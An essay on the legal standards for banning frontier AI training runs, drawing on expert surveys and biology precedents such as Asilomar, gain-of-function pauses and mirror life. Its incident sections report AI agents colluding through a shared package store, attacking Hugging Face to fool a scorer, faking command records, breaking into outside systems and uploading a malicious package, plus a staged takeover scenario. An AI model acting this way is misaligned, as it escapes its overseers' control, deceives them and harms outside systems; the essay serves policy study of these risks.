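A company might plan a training run far larger than any before it. Some experts fear that the resulting system would escape human control and kill everyone, while others find this far-fetched. The legislature could ban the run and threaten the company's staff with prison. Whether it should do so depends heavily on which of the usual standards for coercing people before any harm has happened it applies.

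### Waiting until the danger is close

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A similar standard for research would protect a planned training run, because nobody can show that a catastrophe is likely or would follow at once. The police could act only later, for example if the finished system were already breaking into power stations.

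There are good reasons to wait when a danger is distant. Predictions about the next hour are usually more reliable than predictions about the next decade, and there is still time for persuasion, safety work or a milder law. But waiting makes no sense if there will be no later chance to act. If a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her on Friday, and she can overpower him only on the Monday before, hardly anyone would tell her to wait until Friday.

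Supporters of a moratorium think humanity is in the position of a kidnapper's prisoner, since an escaped superintelligence might prevent anyone from stopping it. This is a good answer to the demand that the danger be imminent, but it doesn't answer the demand that the danger be clear, because the prisoner knows what the kidnapper intends and nobody knows what a superintelligence would do.

### Multiplying the chance by the loss

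Another standard compares expected losses, which are the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. A ban that removed the whole danger could be worthwhile even if it delayed medicines that would have saved millions. But if it only reduced the chance from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 8 million lives on average, minus the deaths caused by the delay.

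But the same calculation would justify coercion on any sufficiently grave claim, however weak the evidence for it. Some people worry that astronomers who send messages to other stars might attract hostile visitors. If officials can't rule out a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and so use that figure, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which seems enough to justify jailing an astronomer. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is only eight lives, but counting ten trillion future people raises it to 10,000.

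Opponents of a ban can also appeal to a tiny chance of extinction. They could claim that a ban has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, because only a superintelligence could have stopped some future plague. The conclusion then depends on which side guesses the larger probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

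The multiplication is sound, but it gives a made-up probability the same weight as one based on thousands of observed cases. One remedy is to require a known mechanism, meaning a chain of causes with some evidence for each step. This would protect the astronomer, since nobody has evidence of hostile visitors. But applying the requirement too strictly would also have prevented some good decisions. In 1854 officials in London removed the handle of a water pump because the doctor John Snow had found that cholera deaths clustered around it, decades before most doctors accepted that a germ caused the disease. A clear pattern of cases can make up for a missing mechanism, but there is no such pattern for extinction.

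Legislators can also require independent confirmation of the danger, so that nobody loses their liberty based only on the claims of one company or campaign group. And they can prefer reversible measures, which do less damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong. A ceiling on training compute is easier to reverse than a prison sentence, because legislators can lift it the following year, while a researcher who has spent ten years in prison cannot get that time back. Even a temporary ceiling has some irreversible effects, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment that it delays.

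### Weak and catastrophic precaution

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A legislature that followed a similar rule for AI could not dismiss the danger merely because it was unproven, and it could easily justify compulsory tests and reports for the planned training run. But the rule doesn't settle how weak the evidence may be, or whether prison is a cost-effective measure. Caution also doesn't have to mean a ban. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, derives a duty of caution partly from the precautionary principle but does not think people should abandon AI research.

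Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require governments to stop an activity until its defenders prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids everything, including the precautions. A ban on AI might lead to deaths, so the rule would prohibit both training an AI system and banning the training. Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, governments may give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome, as long as they also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

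The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to avoid the same paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring consistency. If a certain level of evidence is enough to justify a precaution, officials must check whether evidence at that level also counts against it. Suppose legislators accept any scientifically plausible route to catastrophe as enough to justify a precaution. A permanent worldwide ban might fail Steel's test, because it could plausibly lead to a government with the power to watch everyone. A two-year limit on the largest training runs would probably pass.

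Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, another philosopher, limits her version to catastrophes that could severely harm many millions of people. Governments must understand well how the catastrophe would happen, though they don't need a precise probability. The conditions for it must also be accumulating, and the precautions must not create further threats of catastrophe. These requirements fit climate change, which she has written about extensively, because physicists know how carbon dioxide warms the planet and can measure how much is in the air. They fit AI less well. Researchers can explain why training might produce a system that cheats to get a high score, and such systems are plainly becoming more capable, but researchers cannot explain in comparable detail how one would kill 8 billion people.

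Precaution also depends on how many decisions officials consider together. Suppose each of 200 successive training runs has an independent 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe. An official who considers one run at a time may reasonably approve every one, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, responding to Cappelen and colleagues, points out that the precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to assess the runs together or separately, and that it might require caution about all of them together while forbidding it for each one. Given politicians' record on climate change, she doubts they will take the longer view. I think her point is a strong reason to set rules for a whole class of training runs instead of judging each on its own.

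### What quarantine requires

Quarantine is probably the closest established precedent. A state confines people who may have caught a dangerous disease, even though they have done nothing wrong and may be healthy. In January 2020, the US government quarantined 195 people for 14 days after evacuating them from Wuhan, when nobody knew how deadly the new coronavirus was.

American federal rules allow officials to quarantine someone only if specific facts suggest that she has been exposed to a disease on an official list. They must give her a written order with reasons, reassess it within 72 hours and offer her a medical review. If she breaks the order, she can go to jail for up to a year.

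Courts have sometimes demanded more before letting a state confine someone to prevent the spread of disease. In 1980 West Virginia's highest court ruled that a man with tuberculosis had a right to a lawyer and that the state needed "clear, cogent and convincing" evidence to confine him. In 2014 a judge in Maine declined to confine Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, because she had no symptoms and therefore wasn't infectious, and ordered health monitoring instead. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden in 2005 for detaining a man with HIV without first considering milder measures.

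Doctors who quarantine a patient have usually seen the disease before, can often test for it, and know roughly when the danger will pass. None of this is true of superintelligence. But a company barred from training a model suffers much less than a person confined to a room, so legislators could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a limit on training runs than for a quarantine. They should demand much stronger evidence for the 20-year sentences in the Sanders-Casar bill, which are twenty times the federal maximum for breaking quarantine.

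A moratorium modelled on quarantine would define the forbidden activity precisely and lapse after a fixed period unless officials produced fresh evidence. The people it restrained could challenge it before independent experts.

### What experts estimate

Calculating the expected loss requires a probability, and most of the available figures come from surveys. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%. The survey's organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Alarmed researchers probably didn't skew the result by responding in greater numbers, because the invitation did not mention risk and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median.

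A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that the survey's questions didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But the forecasts do show that some people who work in AI are worried.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already causing harm. But only 4% of the people contacted for the later survey responded.

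The most recent forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel of experts who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause, by each date, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
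|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 10% chance of losing at least that many is an expected loss of at least 80 million lives, as in the earlier example. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

The estimates also depend on how the institute described slow and rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. One of the panel's researchers replied that some participants thought the slow scenario had already come true. AI has improved quickly since that exchange, so the table's bottom row is probably more relevant.

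Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In an earlier survey, the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the wording would affect experts less because most already had considered views.

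Estimates also depend on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among researchers in the 2023 survey. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. More likely, the risks overlap, or some experts write 5% when they mean "small, but I can't rule it out".

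Surveys give legislators good reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't provide a probability precise enough to use in calculating whether to pass a law that could send people to prison.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents' behaviour is better evidence of danger than forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI set its agents exercises that required them to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

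The agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any exercise. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for other agents. In about 7% of the records, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, though only in small tests. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

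The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, which excluded a later intrusion into its own computers, and could redact non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had given misleading answers.

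The break-in shows that agents can get around their developers' controls and cooperate on a large scale without being asked. In that sense, OpenAI lost control of them for several days. But they were trying to pass a test, and they depended on OpenAI's computers. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. To cause extinction, agents would need to keep running after people tried to stop them, and have a reason to kill everyone and the means to do it. The investigators found no evidence of any of these.

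Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, is more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. In the scenario she fears, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually take over its research, while governments come to depend on its systems. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. This is the kind of mechanism Hartzell-Nichols requires, and the incident is evidence for its early steps. The later steps are still conjecture. A reader also suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task.

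### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. At first, Anthropic thought the models had simply believed what they were told.

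In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. It usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the harm.

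In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation. Nobody knows how they would behave if they thought the targets were real. Mythos 5's reasoning also led an automated monitor to misclassify the original incident as harmless.

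Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. The incidents are evidence of carelessness in pursuit of a goal, which could be very dangerous in a more capable system, but not of any aim to seize power. Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it has agreed to let METR examine the incidents independently.

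Outside checks on Anthropic have so far been incomplete. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, went through much heavier editing, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

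Legislators who want independent confirmation before they ban anything have good reason to first require companies to disclose any evidence of danger to a public body. A disclosure law needs much less justification than a ban, and it could produce the evidence that would show whether a ban is justified.

### Whether the public has agreed

Some campaigners point to public opinion instead of expert forecasts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that in October 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

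These figures make it hard for a company to argue that the public has accepted the risk by using its products, but they don't amount to consent to a ban. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may want better tests or a slower pace without wanting anyone to go to prison. And 64% of adults cannot consent for everyone else. A majority can authorise a law by electing legislators who pass it, but the law must still respect the rights of the people it restrains.

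The polls also don't measure the danger. The public on the forecasting panel gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. People can be very concerned about something they think is fairly unlikely. People may also have been unusually anxious in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

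### What would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* examines why 22 experts and forecasters disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, even the sceptics' figure would mean an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. Under either estimate, then, someone who relies only on expected loss might support strong measures, while someone who requires a clear and imminent danger would reject a ban.

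The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by an evaluator such as METR that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to even a very informative question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

Suppose researchers observe something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, a sceptic who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% should raise it to about 1.2%, and a worried expert who had put it at 20% should raise it to about 71%. Both respond correctly to the same evidence but still disagree about what to do.

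Sceptics should become much more worried if agents kept running on outside computers despite serious efforts to stop them, or if models from several companies pursued a goal unrelated to their assigned tasks. The July break-in came closer to the first of these findings than to the second. Either finding would be stronger evidence of danger if independent teams could reproduce the behaviour and explain how training had caused it.

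Supporters of a moratorium should become less worried if harmful behaviour kept falling as models became more capable, including in tests the models could not recognise as tests. Many expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is too powerful to stop, so good behaviour alone would not reassure them much. They would also need a reliable way to examine a model's goals directly, confirmed by people outside the company that built it. Evidence that AI systems had stopped speeding up AI research would also weaken the case for acting now, because there would be more time to wait for better evidence.

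## Precedents from the life sciences

Biologists have several times given up experiments because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated. Some stopped voluntarily, some lost their government funding, and in a few fields continuing would have meant prison. Signatories of the March 2023 letter cited cases like these as proof that society can pause a technology. Society can, but most of these pauses required researchers to give up far less than an AI moratorium would.

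### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually copied this recombinant DNA by putting it into the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so some researchers worried that an altered strain might escape and spread a tumour virus's genes or antibiotic resistance.

After scientists at a 1973 conference raised concerns about recombinant DNA, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published on 26 July, its eleven members asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies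 itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Several of the signers had developed the technique, so they were giving up their own work. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium. The worst penalty anyone had threatened was disapproval from colleagues.

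The halt lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks, showering on the way out and filtering or burning the exhaust air. The participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and any that used more than ten litres of culture to make something harmful.

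They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that required such strains for many experiments. In one class of these strains, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could perpetuate the new DNA under natural conditions. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling one might still release 10,000 that could do so, which helps to explain the limit on volume.

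The guidelines were a condition of NIH grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended them to private companies, but passed none. The companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway.

### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research alarmed some of its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment under the NIH guidelines.

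The council later added three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, though an article in the same newspaper soon after the dispute described six months that stretched into nine. Meanwhile, a board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a man who sold heating oil, questioned scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH rules and some local ones, such as requiring each institution to have a safety manual and train its staff.

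Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead, but his amendment failed and he voted for the board's rules (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). In 1981 the council extended the rules to commercial production, with yearly inspections and an enforcement staff that the companies had to pay for (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Companies still came, and Cambridge now has one of the world's largest clusters of biotechnology firms.

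Cambridge is a better precedent for legal restraint than Asilomar because the city council had authority over people who disagreed with it. It is also evidence that non-experts can make rules for research, since the residents needed only about four months to learn enough to write rules that scientists could work under. But the council never tested its power against a laboratory that refused to stop, and a scientist could avoid a city ban without risking prison by moving the experiment across the river to Boston.

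### Two readings of a harmless outcome

None of the feared epidemics happened. People who dislike precaution conclude that the scientists had frightened themselves and the public over nothing. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to agree. In their view, the pause delayed useful work and nearly led Congress to pass a bad law. Others conclude that the system worked, because scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, developed safer bacteria, and resumed their work with the public's trust.

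The absence of an epidemic is not enough to decide between these readings. If the technique had a 10% chance of starting an epidemic, there was still a 90% chance that it wouldn't, and there would also have been no epidemic if the precautions prevented one.

The scientists' later work is more informative. In 1979 Mark Israel, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH reported that *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules step by step, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment. Laboratories have since done a huge amount of such work, mostly without strict containment, and the epidemics people feared have not occurred, so the danger was probably very small all along.

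The pause was still defensible. Berg's committee didn't know in 1974 that the hazards would prove small, and seven months was a short delay for a chance to find out. The participants at Asilomar had predicted that many of the hazards might turn out "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect", and had planned to loosen the rules if so. The case supports a short halt with a review at the end, but not a long one. A halt of several decades would have deprived patients of synthetic insulin and many other medicines while preventing almost no harm.

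An AI moratorium could copy the short halt, but the tests would be harder to copy. Israel and colleagues could expose mice to altered bacteria and check for infection without risking an epidemic, and they could destroy the mice afterwards. Safety researchers can test existing models in a similar way, but nobody can yet run a safe, small-scale test of an escaped superintelligence.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

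In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The two teams wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Critics thought the altered viruses could themselves start a pandemic.

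In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. The pause lasted a year. Shortly after it ended, the US government published new rules on funding such work (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*). All 39 seem to have kept their promise, which delayed new experiments but did not keep existing knowledge secret. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their methods during the pause, after an American advisory board first asked them to leave out details and then changed its mind.

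The government initiated the second halt. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, though NIH later exempted about half. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal, and within about a year reviewers had approved more of Kawaoka's experiments.

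Officials also had to decide which research the pause covered. NIH continued to fund research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan during this period because it judged that the pause did not apply to it. Critics have disputed that judgment ever since, and the covid pandemic made the dispute far more bitter, although nobody has established that the pandemic began in a laboratory.

President Trump ordered a third halt on 5 May 2025. *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. They missed the deadline, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still paying for risky work on viruses.

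The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which finally appeared in July 2026, ends federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. An independent body reviews borderline projects. Purely computational research remains eligible for federal funding, even if a scientist uses it to design a new microbe, but officials will monitor how AI affects the field.

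Agencies were due to implement the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have written their guidance and set up the reviews. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

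Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) expects the rules to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Biologists have argued for more than ten years about how to define gain-of-function research and still can't agree, even though they have real experiments to examine. Legislators who want to forbid research that "advances AI toward superintelligence" should expect at least as much trouble defining it.

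### Withholding money and sending people to prison

Nobody has a right to other people's money, so taxpayers don't need strong proof of danger before they refuse to fund an experiment that frightens them. But a government that imprisons a scientist for running it takes away freedom she already had, so evidence good enough to justify refusing a grant may be much too weak to justify imprisonment.

The case of Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows how mild a sanction the loss of funding can be. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's permission. NIH withdrew some of his funding, but he did not go to prison.

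But the difference becomes smaller when the state is almost the only customer. If one family buys most of a town's bread, the baker can hardly complain when they stop buying rye. But if they threaten to buy nothing from him for five years should he bake rye for anyone, they are using their money to control what he does for others. The policy of July 2026 combines a refusal with a penalty. Agencies won't pay for the forbidden experiments, which is an ordinary refusal. As a penalty, they may also bar a violator from all federal money for the life sciences for up to five years, and her employer may lose its funding too, which could force a university laboratory to close.

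A scientist with a private sponsor can still lawfully continue such research. Trump's 2025 order told officials to propose legislation within 180 days to close this gap, but according to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would still take a new statute. Private money funds only part of the research on dangerous viruses but nearly all frontier AI, so withholding public funding, the method governments have used most often in biology, would hardly affect the main AI developers.

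### Prison for laboratory work

In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, appears at about that time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the limit law in 1990. Researchers need a licence for any work on human embryos, and no licence can allow them to keep an embryo past the limit. Doing so is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

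Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is the clearest example of a democracy making it a serious crime to continue an experiment that poses no danger to outsiders. British embryologists mostly welcomed the law because it protected their work up to day 14, when some members of Parliament wanted to ban it entirely. The limit also had little effect on their research for a long time, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for nearly two weeks until 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States did so and stopped just short of the limit. Once the rule began to prevent real experiments, more scientists questioned it, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the 14-day limit from its list of absolute prohibitions.

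Warnock defended a limit set in days partly because anyone can count them, and a ceiling on training compute has the same advantage. But legislators would have to keep lowering a compute limit, whereas they could leave the embryo rule alone for decades because an embryo on day 14 is at the same stage now as it was in 1990. Parliament also set the embryo limit to protect the embryo, or to respect people who thought it deserved protection, rather than to prevent a disaster. The rule therefore shows that scientists can work under a limit enforced by criminal law, but not how much danger would justify one.

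Many countries banned human cloning after the 1997 announcement of the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In 2001 a British court held that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. In France the maximum sentence for cloning a person is thirty years. Britain continued to license laboratory research on cloned embryos, so its law forbids only the step that would produce a child.

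Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Bans can't be the only reason, since the United States never passed a federal one and nobody there has done it either. Hardly anyone had a strong reason to try, and the method usually failed. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with women would have caused many miscarriages and probably some badly ill children.

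### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called *CCR5*. Any changes could pass to their children. Three years earlier, scientists at an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to do this before its safety was settled and society broadly agreed to it.

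In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making genetically edited children. Berg's first letter calling for a moratorium had appeared 45 years earlier. The group suggested that each country forbid the practice entirely for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, weighed the reasons for and against, and found broad agreement among its citizens. Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody implanted them. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 sets similar conditions but, unlike the *Nature* proposal, does not say who would judge whether they had been met, or when.

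That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific law against implanting edited embryos. It also found that they had forged ethics documents and that a second pregnancy had produced a third edited child. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

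Lander and colleagues wanted to restrain scientists who might act later, while the court punished people who had already put three children at risk. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father's HIV from reaching his child. Few people objected that the sentence violated free inquiry. It is therefore a good precedent for punishing a developer who forges safety documents and releases a dangerous system, but a poor one for jailing someone whose training run has hurt nobody.

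The case also shows that agreement among scientists is a weak safeguard. Everyone in recombinant DNA research complied in 1974, but in 2018 one man with a small team broke a norm that nearly all his colleagues accepted. The world learned of the twins because a journalist found his trial in a register and he had videos ready to publish, not because inspectors caught him. But publicity and the threat of punishment may have stopped the next person. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos, but held back after his country's health ministry called the plan premature.

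### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins use one form and natural DNA the other, and the body's defences have evolved to fit those shapes. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Much of the immune system, and the viruses that usually kill bacteria, could fail to recognise it because they wouldn't fit its reversed molecules.

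In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror organism might cause an unstoppable pandemic and destroy crops and ecosystems. They also published a 299-page technical report and called for a ban on research that could lead to such an organism (Zimmer, 2024). Some had worked toward creating mirror life before changing their minds. They acknowledged that compelling evidence could prove them wrong.

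Nobody has built a mirror organism, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years. The biologist Kate Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small field who was interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to (Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025 and concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. A UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and two private foundations have refused to fund the work (ECOticias). The American policy of July 2026 rules out federal money for creating such organisms, but no government has yet made creating them a crime.

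Scientists still disagree about how early to stop. A mirror bacterium would need a mirror ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, and several groups are trying to make artificial ribosomes for other reasons. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who warn against mirror life, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". Other researchers think a mirror ribosome would be a useful tool and is far from a living cell. Campaigners face the same choice over AI, since a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, while a ban on its "precursors" would prohibit much harmless work.

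Not everyone accepts the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told the magazine that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune reactions in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that a few antibiotics would work, but describes it as doubtful that anyone could protect every threatened species. Researchers can settle some of this by testing individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, and one British research centre is offering grants for such tests.

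### How far the comparison with AI goes

The table sets the cases beside frontier AI on the four points that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Commercial stakes at the time | Number of actors | Ease of detection | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Almost none yet | A small field | Hard, but scientists published | Safer strains and milder experiments |
| Gain-of-function research | Low | A few dozen specialist teams | Hard outside grant reviews | Partial: weakened viruses, tracking wild strains |
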